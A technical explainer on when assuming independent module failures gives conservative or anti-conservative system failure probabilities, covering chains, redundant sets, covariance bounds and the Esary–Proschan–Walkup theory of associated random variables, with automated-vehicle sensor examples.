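# When assuming independent module failures is conservative and when it is anti-conservative

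## Module failures and the independence product

Reliability theory is the branch of applied probability that derives how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. Engineers apply it to aircraft, power networks and, more recently, automated vehicles. In these vehicles, data typically pass from sensors and perception software to a planner, which chooses a path, and then to a controller, which steers and brakes. Testing a single part gives a failure probability for that part but does not show how often two parts fail on the same occasion, so engineers commonly multiply the separate probabilities as if the failures were independent. The result may be too high or too low, depending on the system's layout and how its failures coincide.

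### Failures on a demand

A *module* is a system component with its own specification, and a *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road ahead of an automated car. The module failure F_i is the event that module i violates its specification on a given demand. Its probability, p_i, is an average over the demands the system meets in service, so the same camera has a different p_i in a sunny city than in a foggy one. For a neural network that labels images, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) defines failure as the network's output h_i(x) differing from the correct label y of the input x.

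Safety targets for road vehicles are often rates per kilometre or per hour instead. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the conversion given in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards caused by the limits of a vehicle's sensors and software rather than by broken parts. The expected number of late detections per kilometre is the number of encounters with objects per kilometre times the probability of a late detection in one encounter. Every p_i below is a per-encounter probability.

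Suppose a camera fails with probability p = 0.001 per demand and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, fails with p = 0.002. Over a million demands, the camera will fail about 1,000 times and the lidar about 2,000 times. The two values of p are *marginal* probabilities because each concerns only one module. The *joint* probability P(F_1 ∩ F_2) is the probability that both modules fail on the same demand. The camera's 1,000 failures may all occur either when the lidar works or when it fails, so the marginals allow any joint probability from 0 to 0.001.

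The two failures are *independent* if P(F_1 ∩ F_2) = p_1 p_2, which here is 0.000002, or two demands in a million. Equivalently, the lidar fails on 0.2% of demands whether or not the camera fails. Module failures can also be dependent. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), one route to an accident requires perception and the driving policy (the software that decides what the car does) to mishandle the same instance of a hazardous situation. In some of the experiments, the policy fails at a rate of 0.001 after a perception failure, and at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ after a correct and timely detection. These rates were chosen rather than measured, but they illustrate dependence clearly, because the policy fails a hundred or a thousand times as often after a perception failure.

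Three or more modules fail independently when the product rule holds for every subset of them, not just every pair. Suppose modules A and B each fail half the time, independently, and module C fails exactly when one of A and B fails and the other works. Any two of the three modules fail independently, but all three never fail together, even though the product of their failure probabilities is 1/8.

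### Chains, redundant sets and coherent systems

A *series system*, or chain, fails if any of its modules fails. A *parallel system*, or redundant system, fails only if all its modules fail. Huseby and Dahl's *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, a University of Oslo course text, describes both with a structure function φ, which gives the state of the system for every combination of module states. Let x_i be 1 if module i works and 0 if it fails, and let φ be 1 if the system works and 0 if it fails. Then φ = min(x_1, …, x_n) for a chain and φ = max(x_1, …, x_n) for a parallel system. The same text draws systems as block diagrams, with modules on lines that run from left to right. The system works if some route across the diagram passes only through working modules. Safety analysts often prefer a fault tree, which traces an accident back to basic events through logical gates.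 In a fault tree, a chain becomes an "or" gate and a redundant system becomes an "and" gate.

Many real designs mix the two patterns, but engineers nearly always take them to be *coherent*, meaning that repairing a module never makes the system worse. In *System Structure and the Existence of a System Life*, Esary and Marshall (1963) stated informally that better performance by the components does not impair the system. In terms of φ, changing any x_i from 0 to 1 never changes φ from 1 to 0. (Huseby and Dahl call such a system monotone, and reserve "coherent" for a monotone system in which every component also affects the system in at least one state of the others.) Software can violate this condition when an error in one module happens to cancel an error in another.

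Except for trivial systems that always work or always fail, a coherent system works whenever all its modules work and fails whenever all of them fail. So among nontrivial coherent systems built from the same modules, a chain fails on the most combinations of module states and a parallel system fails on the fewest.

### The two products

A chain works only if every module works. If the failures are independent, so are the successes, and the probability that all n modules work is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). The chain therefore fails with probability

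1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

A redundant set fails only if every module fails, which under independence has probability

∏ p_i.

Each of these is an *independence product*, a system failure probability computed from the p_i alone by multiplying as if failures were independent. The chain formula multiplies the modules' probabilities of working, while the formula for a redundant set multiplies their probabilities of failing. When the p_i are small, the chain formula gives a result very close to their sum. For a camera and a lidar in series, the independence product is 1 − 0.999 × 0.998 = 0.002998, and the sum is 0.003. In parallel, their independence product is 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002, about 1,500 times smaller than in series.

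Huseby and Dahl's derivation, which works with reliabilities (the probabilities 1 − p_i that the modules work), uses independence at a single step, where it replaces the expected value of a product with the product of the expected values. Without that step, the result depends on the full joint distribution of the module states, and the module reliabilities alone give only upper and lower bounds. Four modules have sixteen combinations of working and failing, so the full distribution requires fifteen probabilities, while the independence product requires four. For ten modules, the full distribution requires 1,023 probabilities and the independence product requires ten.

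### Why engineers multiply

The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998), a report on certification by the US aviation regulator, describes independence as an idealization that analysts often adopt routinely because it simplifies the analysis, and notes that the consequences can be severe. Its example is an aircraft with two engines. If each engine fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that a given engine fails within τ hours is 1 − e^(−λτ), and squaring this gives the independence product for the loss of both. But a crew that reacts to one failing engine may shut down the healthy one by mistake. The product omits this way of losing both engines, and the report adds a parameter, λ*, to cover it.

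The cost of evidence is a harder obstacle than the algebra. Suppose a tester wants to show that a failure probability is no higher than p. If it were as high as p, the chance of seeing no failure in N demands would be (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). To bring that chance down to α the tester needs

N ≥ −ln(α) / p

demands without a single failure, which for α = 5% is about 3/p. Showing 0.001 for the camera takes some 3,000 demands, and 0.002 for the lidar some 1,500. If the tester splits the permitted 5% between the two tests, the total rises to about 5,500. A direct test of the pair at 0.000002 takes 1.5 million. ISO 21448 contains the same formula, with distance in place of demands, and Betschinske and colleagues spell out what happens if the hazardous behaviour does occur before the distance is complete: the system has failed the test, and the developer may have to modify it and start a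 new one.

For a whole vehicle, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Labelling them would cost over a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. Testing two redundant networks separately and multiplying their failure probabilities reduces the estimate to 52 million frames, which would cost about 40 million euros at the same price per frame. (The reduction factor uses a tolerance per kilometre, while this scenario counts one frame every ten metres. With a tolerance per frame, the saving would be another ten times larger.)

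The saving depends entirely on independence, and checking for independence cancels it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the failures of two networks are close enough to uncorrelated for the product to be usable takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes a similar problem for programs that run in several separately written versions. At the very high reliabilities in question, direct testing takes an impractical amount of time, and no experiment can justify the assumption that the versions fail independently.

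The independence assumption usually rests on an engineering argument or has no explicit justification. Betschinske and colleagues explain that an annex of ISO 21448 lets a developer set separate and much lighter validation targets for redundant channels. To do so, the developer must analyse whether the channels share failure modes, and either verify their independence or include the dependence in the statistical model. In everyday practice, however, the algorithms that fuse camera, lidar and radar data often rely implicitly on the sensors degrading independently, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That is reasonable when low sun blinds the camera but the radar can still measure range, and less reasonable when a software fault corrupts or delays the data before fusion.

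### Conservative and anti-conservative calculations

A calculation of a failure probability is *conservative* if it gives at least the true value, and *anti-conservative* if it gives less. Suppose the camera and the lidar fail together on one demand in 100,000 (0.00001). Their independence product of 0.000002 is then anti-conservative, too low by a factor of five. An estimate of 0.0001 would be conservative, too high by a factor of ten.

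The car is the same in both cases, and with the invented figure it misses a pedestrian a hundred times less often than it would with the camera alone. Here "conservative" and "anti-conservative" describe the calculation, not the design, so either kind of number can belong to an excellent design or a poor one. Workshop usage is a little different, since a "conservative design" there is one with generous margins.

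A product can also be wrong because its factors are wrong, for example if the camera's p_i comes only from tests in good weather. This is a serious problem in practice, but a separate one. From here on, we assume the p_i are correct, so any error in the product comes from dependence between the failures.

### A running example

The camera and the lidar now become part of a small driving system, together with a planner that fails with probability 0.0001 and a controller that fails with probability 0.00001. In the block diagram, a line enters from the left and splits into two branches, with the camera on the upper branch and the lidar on the lower. The branches rejoin, and the line runs on through the planner and then through the controller to the right-hand edge. A route across exists if at least one sensor works and the planner and the controller both work. The system therefore fails on the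 event

(F_camera ∩ F_lidar) ∪ F_planner ∪ F_controller.

In this example, "camera" and "lidar" each include their own detection software, and either can alert the planner without the other. A single network that fused both data streams would be one module with one failure probability, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that such a design can be assessed only by direct testing. A sensor fails when it misses an object. The example ignores false alarms, which become more frequent when the planner acts on a report from either sensor. The planner fails only when it violates its own specification. If both sensors miss the pedestrian and the planner chooses a sensible path for the empty road they report, only the sensors have failed.

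An engineer who has only the four module probabilities will estimate the system's failure probability with three multiplications. The first combines the failure probabilities of the two sensors, 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002. The other two combine the probabilities that the sensor pair, the planner and the controller work, 0.999998 × 0.9999 × 0.99999. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a system failure probability of about 0.000112, or one failure in roughly 9,000 demands. None of the module tests recorded how often two modules fail on the same demand, so the engineer needs to know which of the three multiplications can be made without risk of underestimating the failure probability.

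## Why the same dependence moves chains and redundant systems in opposite directions

The camera's 1,000 failures and the lidar's 2,000 in a million demands add up to 3,000 module failures. If no two of them coincide, 3,000 different demands have a failed sensor. If the sensors fail together on ten demands, only 2,990 do. A chain of the two sensors fails on every demand with a failed sensor, so the ten coincidences reduce its failures by ten. A redundant pair fails only on the coincidences, so its failures rise from zero to ten. In terms of probabilities,

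p_1 + p_2 = P(at least one fails) + P(both fail).

The module probabilities fix the left-hand side, so dependence can raise one term on the right only by lowering the other by the same amount.

### Two modules

To compare these probabilities with the independence products, let c be the amount by which the joint failure probability exceeds its product:

c = P(F_1 ∩ F_2) − p_1p_2.

By this definition, the redundant pair fails with probability p_1p_2 + c. The chain fails with probability

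P(F_1 ∪ F_2) = p_1 + p_2 − P(F_1 ∩ F_2)

= (p_1 + p_2 − p_1p_2) − c

= [1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)] − c,

where the expression in square brackets is the chain's independence product. A positive c makes the redundant pair's product too low by c, which is anti-conservative, and the chain's product too high by c, which is conservative. A negative c reverses both.

Statisticians call c the *covariance* of the two failures. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a success, the covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, which is the definition above. It enters all four combinations of module states:

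| | Module 2 fails | Module 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| **Module 1 fails** | p_1p_2 + c | p_1(1 − p_2) − c |
| **Module 1 works** | (1 − p_1)p_2 − c | (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) + c |

The c terms cancel across each row and down each column, so testing the two modules separately cannot reveal c. The probability that both modules work exceeds the product of their separate probabilities of working by c, and the probability that both fail exceeds the corresponding product by the same amount. *On Measures of Dependence* (Kotz and Soong, 1977) gives the same equality for any two random variables, such as the lifetimes of two machine parts, and uses Lehmann's term *positive quadrant dependence* for pairs in which this difference is never negative. For modules that either work or fail on a demand, the condition reduces to c ≥ 0. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) derives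 both halves of the result for AI agents, which may work in a chain or back one another up.

If the camera and the lidar fail together on one demand in 100,000, as in the earlier example, c is 0.000008. The redundant pair's failure probability is then five times its value under independence, but the chain's is less than 0.3% lower, at 0.00299 instead of 0.002998.

### The size of the errors relative to the result

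The correlation coefficient ρ puts the covariance on a scale that runs from −1 to 1:

ρ = c / √(p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2)).

For two modules with the same failure probability p, this gives c = ρp(1 − p). Let p be 0.001 and ρ be 0.01. After one module has failed, the other still works about 99 times in 100. Even this weak correlation makes c 0.00000999 and raises the redundant pair's failure probability to 0.000011, 11 times the 0.000001 expected under independence. The chain's failure probability falls from 0.001999 to 0.001989, or by 0.5%.

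Dividing c by each independence product shows where the difference comes from. The redundant pair's true failure probability is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p times its product, or roughly 1 + ρ/p when p is small. The chain's is lower than its product by a fraction ρ(1 − p)/(2 − p), or roughly ρ/2. With ρ = 0.01, the formulas give:

| Failure probability of each module | Redundant pair: true value ÷ product | Chain: reduction from product |
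|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.47% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.50% |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.50% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.50% |
| 0.00001 | 1,001 | 0.50% |

At a fixed correlation, multiplying the modules' failure probabilities gives a less accurate estimate for a redundant pair, in relative terms, as the modules improve. With a correlation of 0.01, reducing each module's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the product a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred million, but lowers the pair's true failure probability only about elevenfold. The chain's relative error hardly changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a much higher correlation, 0.92, between two agents running the same language model.

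### What the module probabilities allow

Even when c is unknown, the module failure probabilities limit both results, because two modules cannot fail together more often than either fails alone. If each module fails with probability 0.001, the redundant pair fails with probability between 0 and 0.001, and the chain fails with probability between 0.001 and 0.002. Both probabilities equal 0.001 when the modules always fail on the same demands, since the two layouts then perform identically.

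Assuming independence gives a failure probability near the bottom of the possible range for the redundant pair and near the top for the chain. The pair's estimate is 0.000001, and the true value could be up to a thousand times as large but at most 0.000001 lower. The chain's estimate is 0.001999, and the true value could be about half that but at most about 0.05% higher.

Rare failures can also have a strong positive correlation but only a very weak negative one. With p = 0.001 for both modules, the correlation can be as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.001, because independent failures coincide on only one demand in a million and removing those coincidences changes little. The maximum correlation is lower when the modules have unequal failure probabilities. Even if every camera failure were also a lidar failure, the correlation would be only about 0.71, because half of the lidar's failures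 would still happen alone.

For n modules the limits, which statisticians call Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, are

max(0, Σp_i − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min p_i,

max p_i ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, Σp_i).

Some joint distribution reaches each limit, so nobody can tighten the limits without more information. Bhardwaj and colleagues find them too weak for many AI pipelines. If four agents in a chain each work with probability 0.75, the chain works with probability 0.32 under independence, but the guaranteed minimum is zero. The lower limit is very tight for reliable modules. If four modules each fail with probability 0.001, they all work with probability at least 0.996, compared with 0.996006 under independence.

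Neither error can reverse the ranking of the two layouts. Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of copula functions in error assessment*, prove that a redundant system survives at least as often as a chain of the same modules, even when independence is assumed for one and not the other. This is because, under either assumption, a redundant system fails no more often than any one of its modules, and a chain fails at least as often as that module.

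### Adding up a chain

A chain's failure probability is at most Σp_i whatever the dependence between modules, which removes most of the reason for multiplying the modules' success probabilities. To prove this limit, let N be the number of modules that fail on a demand, and let I be 1 if the chain fails and 0 if it works. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so the mean of N is Σp_i even when failures are dependent. The chain fails only when N is at least 1, so I never exceeds N. The mean of I, which is the chain's failure probability, therefore never exceeds Σp_i.

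The same count shows how little the sum gives away. Suppose for a moment that the modules really do fail independently. The sum then exceeds the independence product by the mean of N − I. A demand with N failures contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs of failed modules, and N − I is never larger than this number of pairs. With no failures or one, both are 0. With two failures both are 1, and with three N − I is 2 and there are 3 pairs. Under independence the mean number of failed pairs is the sum of p_ip_j over all pairs of modules, and therefore

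0 ≤ Σp_i − [1 − ∏(1 − p_i)] ≤ Σ_{i<j} p_ip_j.

This inequality holds however the real modules fail, because both sides depend only on the p_i. It also limits how anti-conservative a chain's product can be. The true failure probability is at most Σp_i, which exceeds the failure probability computed from the product by at most Σ_{i<j} p_ip_j.

Consider a chain of 100 modules that each fail with probability 0.0001, where any module failure breaks the chain. Adding these probabilities gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the chain's failure probability, whatever the dependence between modules. Assuming independence gives 0.00995. The bound is only 0.5% higher, so the independence assumption gains almost nothing here. This holds only when the sum of the failure probabilities is small. For ten modules that each fail with probability 0.1, the sum is 1, which is uninformative as a bound, while independence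 gives 0.65.

The conservative error can be large in a long chain. If the 100 modules always failed on the same demands, the chain would fail with probability 0.0001, and both the sum and the product would be about 100 times too high. An engineer might then reject an adequate design or buy better modules than the chain needs.

In the small driving system, the sensor pair, the planner and the controller form a chain. Its failure probability is at most

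P(both sensors fail) + 0.0001 + 0.00001.

This sum replaces two of the engineer's three multiplications and raises the estimate of 0.000112 by about one part in 100,000. The engineer cannot replace the remaining multiplication, 0.001 × 0.002 for the two sensors, in the same way. Given only the module probabilities, the sensors could fail together with probability up to 0.001, which makes the bound on the whole system 0.00111, about ten times the estimate.

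### Three or more modules

With two modules, the sign of one covariance decides both errors. With three, the covariances of the pairs, c_12, c_13 and c_23, are not enough. Let d be the error in the product for the redundant set:

d = P(all three fail) − p_1p_2p_3.

The probability that at least one module fails is the sum of the three p_i, minus the joint probabilities of the three pairs, plus the joint probability of all three. Replacing each joint probability by the corresponding product turns this expression into the chain's independence product. Subtraction then gives

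P(at least one fails) − [1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)] = d − (c_12 + c_13 + c_23).

If every pair of modules is independent, the covariances are zero, and the products for the chain and the redundant set are both wrong by d in the same direction.

The earlier example of modules A, B and C is such a case. A and B each fail on the toss of a separate fair coin, and C fails when exactly one of them does. The three never fail together, but all three work on a quarter of demands, because C works whenever A and B both do. If C instead fails when A and B both fail or both work, every pair is still independent, but all three fail together on a quarter of demands and never all work together.

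| | Independence product | C fails if A and B differ | C fails if A and B agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant set fails | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Chain fails | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1 |

Both products are conservative if C fails when the other two modules disagree, and anti-conservative if C fails when they agree. Testing the modules in pairs cannot distinguish these two cases from each other or from full independence.

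Rare failures can behave the same way. Suppose three modules each fail with probability 0.001, and whenever any two fail, the third fails too. If all three fail together on one demand in a million, every pair is exactly independent. But a triple-redundant design would fail with probability 0.000001, a thousand times the 0.000000001 it would have if all three modules were independent. The chain also fails more often than it would under full independence, though only by 0.03%.

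Positive correlation in every pair does not determine whether assuming independence is conservative either. If the triple failures happen on 1.2 demands in a million, all three pairwise correlations are positive and the chain's product is still slightly too low. If instead each pair of modules fails together on ten demands in a million but all three never do, each pair fails together ten times as often as independence would predict, yet the product for the triple-redundant design is conservative.

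Bhardwaj and colleagues give an identity that locates the missing information. Let h_i be 1 if module i works and 0 if it fails, and let r_i = 1 − p_i. For three modules, the identity reads

P(all work) − r_1r_2r_3 = Cov(h_1, h_2h_3) + r_1 Cov(h_2, h_3).

The term Cov(h_1, h_2h_3) is the covariance between module 1 working and modules 2 and 3 both working. With the coins, it is 1/8 when C fails on disagreement and −1/8 when C fails on agreement, although all the pairwise covariances are zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues' conclusion that dependence only helps a chain is true if every covariance in the identity is non-negative, but positive correlations between pairs do not guarantee this condition.

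Pairwise data do not determine the size of the error, even when its direction is clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two joint distributions for three modules that each work with probability 0.6. In both, any two modules work together with probability 0.465. All three work together with probability 0.392 in one distribution and 0.330 in the other, so a chain would fail on 61% or 67% of demands, whereas assuming independence gives 78%. A redundant set of the same modules would fail on 20% or 27% of demands, whereas assuming independence gives 6.4%. Under both distributions, the independence assumption overstates the chain's failure rate and understates the redundant set's, but an engineer with only pairwise data cannot tell which distribution applies.

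### Over-assessment and under-assessment

Statisticians have studied errors of this kind since at least 1984, when Moeschberger and Klein examined chains of modules with exponentially distributed lifetimes. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) covers both chains and redundant systems of n modules. It uses each module's lifetime T_i instead of its success on a demand, but the same algebra applies because at any fixed time t a module has either survived or failed.

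The relative error in a system's survival probability is the true value minus the independence product, divided by the product. A positive error is called *under-assessment* and is conservative. A negative error is called *over-assessment* and is anti-conservative, because overstating the survival probability understates the failure probability.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues connect the two errors with two kinds of dependence. Lifetimes are *positively upper orthant dependent* if, for every choice of times t_1, …, t_n,

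P(T_1 > t_1, …, T_n > t_n) ≥ ∏ P(T_i > t_i).

They are *positively lower orthant dependent* if the same inequality holds with ≤ in place of > inside the probabilities. The upper condition is about modules surviving together, which matters for a chain, and the lower condition is about modules failing together, which matters for a redundant system. The two conditions are equivalent for two modules but not for three. In the coin example, when C fails on disagreement, all three modules work together more often than they would if they were independent, but they also fail together less often.

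Proposition 2.1 of the paper has the wrong label for chains. A chain's survival is labelled as over-assessed exactly when the lifetimes are positively upper orthant dependent, but by the paper's own definition it is under-assessed. Under this dependence, the true survival probability is at least the product of the modules' survival probabilities, so the relative error is positive or zero. The proof starts from the correct inequality, and only the label is wrong. The proposition's label for redundant systems, over-assessment under positive lower orthant dependence, is correct.

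Proposition 2.2 confirms the correction, since it states that for two modules the errors of the chain and the redundant pair have opposite signs. Proposition 2.1 as printed would make both errors over-assessments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also label the survival of a chain correctly in their companion paper on copulas, which are functions that combine marginal distributions into a joint one. The word "exactly" is too strong, because orthant dependence is sufficient for the stated direction of error but not necessary. It requires the inequality to hold for every combination of times, even when they differ between modules, while a chain's survival depends only on whether all modules last beyond one common time t.

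One example in Bhattacharjee and colleagues has a separate problem. It leaves common shocks out of the modules' failure rates, which reverses the direction of the error. The example uses the Marshall–Olkin model, in which random shocks destroy single modules or groups of modules. Suppose each of two modules suffers its own shocks at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and a common shock destroys both at a rate of 0.0001 per hour. Each module then fails at a total rate of 0.0011 per hour. Over one hour, the chain fails with probability 0.0021, and the independence product is 0.0022, which is conservative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead compare the chain with independent modules that suffer only their own shocks. That calculation gives 0.0020, so they report over-assessment.

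Their results for the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern family of distributions reproduce the pattern of the coins with continuous lifetimes. If S_i is the probability that module i survives past a given time, all n modules survive with probability

∏S_i × [1 + γ∏(1 − S_i)],

where γ lies between −1 and 1. Any smaller group of the modules is independent, so γ measures a dependence that appears only when all n are considered together. The errors for the chain and the redundant system have opposite signs when n is even and the same sign when n is odd. With three modules and a positive γ, both products are conservative, and with a negative γ both are anti-conservative.

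*Positive orthant dependence* requires both the upper and the lower inequality to hold for every subset of the modules. Under it, the independence product is conservative for any chain of those modules and anti-conservative for any redundant set. Ten modules have 1,013 subsets of two or more, too many to check one by one, but a stronger property called association implies all the inequalities.

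## Association of random variables and the theorem of Esary, Proschan and Walkup

Esary, Proschan and Walkup introduced association in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a Boeing research laboratory report dated October 1966. They wanted to extend the minimal cut bound, a lower limit on the reliability of a coherent system, to components that are repaired and returned to service. Esary and Proschan had derived the bound in 1963 for components that fail independently and stay failed. While the report was being typed, the three learned that Lehmann, who introduced positive quadrant dependence, had written a manuscript on related ideas.

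The report by Esary, Proschan and Walkup covers only variables with finitely many values, which is enough for modules that either work or fail on a demand. They removed that restriction in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (*Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, 1967) and left the reliability application for a later paper.

### The definition

Esary and colleagues begin with the ordinary condition on two variables S and T, Cov[S, T] ≥ 0, and strengthen it twice. The covariance must stay non-negative when any non-decreasing functions f and g replace the variables, so that

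Cov[f(S), g(T)] ≥ 0.

It must also stay non-negative when each function depends on both variables:

Cov[F(S, T), G(S, T)] ≥ 0.

This last condition extends directly to n variables. Random variables T_1, …, T_n are *associated* if

Cov[F(T_1, …, T_n), G(T_1, …, T_n)] ≥ 0

for every pair of non-decreasing functions F and G, meaning functions that never fall when one of the T_i rises.

Let X_i be 1 if module i works on a demand and 0 if it fails. A non-decreasing function of these states that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the structure function of a coherent system, if we count the trivial systems that always work or always fail. So if the module states are associated, the probability that any two coherent systems built from these modules both work is at least the product of their separate probabilities of working, even if the systems share modules.

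The coin example shows that association requires more than non-negative covariance between pairs, since every pairwise covariance in it is zero. Let C fail when A and B differ, and compare module A with a redundant pair made of B and C. Module A works on half of demands and the pair works on three quarters. Both would work on three eighths of demands if they were independent, but they do so on only a quarter. The covariance between A and the pair is therefore −1/8, so the module states are not associated. If C instead fails when A and B agree, the covariance of −1/8 in the identity from Bhardwaj and colleagues also rules out association.

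Even two variables can satisfy the intermediate condition without being associated, provided they have more than two values. Esary and colleagues give a suitable distribution. Read its three values as the condition of a sensor, which may be blind, degraded or clear:

| | Second sensor blind | Second sensor degraded | Second sensor clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First sensor blind** | 15/64 | 0 | 8/64 |
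| **First sensor degraded** | 0 | 18/64 | 0 |
| **First sensor clear** | 8/64 | 0 | 15/64 |

The two sensors have positive quadrant dependence, meaning that for any choice of thresholds, both exceed their thresholds at least as often as they would if they were independent. Suppose one function of the car works only if neither sensor is blind, and another works only if at least one sensor is clear. The first is available with probability 33/64 and the second with probability 31/64. Both are available with probability 15/64, or 0.234, which is below the product of those two probabilities, 0.250. The functions are therefore negatively dependent, which could not happen if the sensors were associated.

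The definition covers every non-decreasing function, but it is enough to check functions with values 0 and 1. To see why, let F take the values f_1 < f_2 < … < f_k, and let Γ_i be 1 when F is at least f_i and 0 otherwise. Each Γ_i is non-decreasing, and

F = f_1 + (f_2 − f_1)Γ_2 + … + (f_k − f_{k−1})Γ_k.

Writing G as a similar staircase turns Cov[F, G] into a positively weighted sum of covariances between 0–1 functions. The sum is nonnegative if every one of those covariances is. In *STK3405*, the lecture slides for their Oslo course, Huseby and Dahl take the 0–1 version as the definition and derive the general one from it.

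### Building associated sets

Four properties let an engineer establish association without going through pairs of functions.

**Any subset of a set of associated variables is associated.** A function of the subset is also a function of the full set, and is constant in the other variables, so the definition of association covers it.

**A single variable is associated.** This is less obvious than it looks, because F(T) and G(T) may be quite different functions. Let T′ be an independent copy of T. If T is larger than T′, neither F(T) − F(T′) nor G(T) − G(T′) is negative, and if T is smaller, neither is positive. The product

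[F(T) − F(T′)] × [G(T) − G(T′)]

is therefore never negative. Its mean is 2 Cov[F(T), G(T)], so the covariance is not negative either. Esary and colleagues rely here on Chebyshev's inequality for similarly ordered sequences, which this argument proves.

**If two associated sets are independent of each other, their union is associated.** Call the sets S and T, and split the covariance of two non-decreasing functions into two parts:

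Cov[F, G] = E_S{Cov_T[F, G]} + Cov_S{E_T[F], E_T[G]}.

The subscripts show which set is varying. In the first part, S is fixed, so F and G are non-decreasing functions of T alone, and their covariance is non-negative at every value of S. In the second part, averaging F and G over T leaves two functions of S. These are non-decreasing because T has the same distribution whatever S is, and their covariance is non-negative because S is associated. If S and T were dependent, a rise in S could make low values of T more likely, and the averages could fall.

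**Non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated.** Suppose T_1, …, T_n are associated and each S_j is a non-decreasing function of them. Let F and G be non-decreasing functions of the S_j. Raising any T_i cannot lower any S_j, so it cannot lower F or G. F and G are therefore also non-decreasing functions of the T_i, and their covariance is non-negative because the T_i are associated.

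Independent variables are associated because each is associated on its own and, by the union property, the set stays associated as each one is added. Variables that always rise and fall together are also associated, because they are all non-decreasing functions of one variable. The 1967 paper adds that if a sequence of associated sets of variables converges in distribution, the limit is also associated.

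### Modules that work or fail

For two modules, the whole definition reduces to one covariance. Only six non-decreasing functions of X and Y take the values 0 and 1. They are the constants 0 and 1, the variables X and Y themselves, their product XY (a chain) and their maximum (a redundant pair). Apart from X and Y, any two of these functions are ordered, with one never exceeding the other. If Γ never exceeds Δ, then ΓΔ = Γ and

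Cov[Γ, Δ] = E[Γ](1 − E[Δ]) ≥ 0.

Only the pair X and Y is left to check, so two modules are associated exactly when c, the covariance of their failures, is nonnegative. *Relationships Among Some Notions of Bivariate Dependence* (Esary and Proschan, 1967) notes that several definitions of positive dependence also coincide in this case.

It does not matter whether the engineer codes a working module as 1 or as 0. Let Y_i = 1 − X_i, which is 1 when module i fails. For each non-decreasing 0–1 function Γ, define its *dual*

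Γ^D(x) = 1 − Γ(1 − x),

where 1 − x swaps the state of every module. The dual is also non-decreasing, and Γ(Y) = 1 − Γ^D(X). Subtracting two quantities from 1 does not change their covariance, so

Cov[Γ(Y), Δ(Y)] = Cov[Γ^D(X), Δ^D(X)] ≥ 0.

If the module successes are associated, so are the failures. But a set that mixes successes with failures is not associated in general, because a module's success and its own failure have negative covariance.

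The inequalities for chains and redundant sets now follow. If the states are associated, set F = X_1 and G = X_2X_3…X_n. Both are non-decreasing, so

E[X_1X_2…X_n] ≥ E[X_1] × E[X_2…X_n].

By the subset property, X_2, …, X_n are associated too, and the same step separates X_2 from the rest. After n − 1 steps,

P(all modules work) ≥ ∏(1 − p_i).

Swapping successes and failures gives

P(all modules fail) ≥ ∏p_i.

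When module states are associated, the independence product is thus conservative for every chain and anti-conservative for every redundant set. Both inequalities also hold for every subset, so association implies positive orthant dependence. Association also makes each covariance in the identity from Bhardwaj and colleagues non-negative, which pairwise correlations could not guarantee.

The same reasoning applies to groups of modules. Suppose two redundant pairs are built from modules that each fail with probability 0.001, and tests show that each pair fails completely on one demand in 100,000. Multiplying the two measured figures gives 10⁻¹⁰ for the probability that all four modules fail, a hundred times the 10⁻¹² given by multiplying the four separate probabilities. If the modules are associated, even the larger figure is anti-conservative, because it accounts for the dependence within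 each pair but not the dependence between them.

*A general theory of some positive dependence notions* (Shaked, 1982) describes a family of conditions weaker than association but stronger than positive orthant dependence. Each condition requires the inequality that defines association to hold for only some pairs of events. Association is more useful than positive orthant dependence because non-decreasing functions of associated variables are also associated. Quadrant dependence may not carry over to such functions, as the two car functions in the sensor example show.

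### Modules with shared causes

Suppose two computers share one power supply. Each has faults of its own with probability 0.001, the supply fails with probability 0.0001, and these three causes are independent. A computer works only if it has no fault of its own and the supply works. Its state is therefore a non-decreasing function of the causes, and the states of the two computers are associated. Each computer fails with probability 0.0011, so assuming independence gives a probability of 0.0000012 that both fail. The true probability is 0.000101, about 83 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from failure of the supply.

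An engineer can establish the direction of this error without checking any pair of functions, by listing the causes and arguing that they are independent or associated and that improving any one of them never makes a module fail. The modules are then associated, and so are any coherent subsystems built from them. The same steps cover lifetimes in the Marshall–Olkin shock model, where each module lasts until its own shock or the common shock, whichever comes first. They also apply when the modules are independent. *Bivariate Dependence Properties of Order Statistics* notes that the ordered values of independent variables have non-negative covariances, so if the variables are lifetimes, a late first failure tends to go with a late second one.

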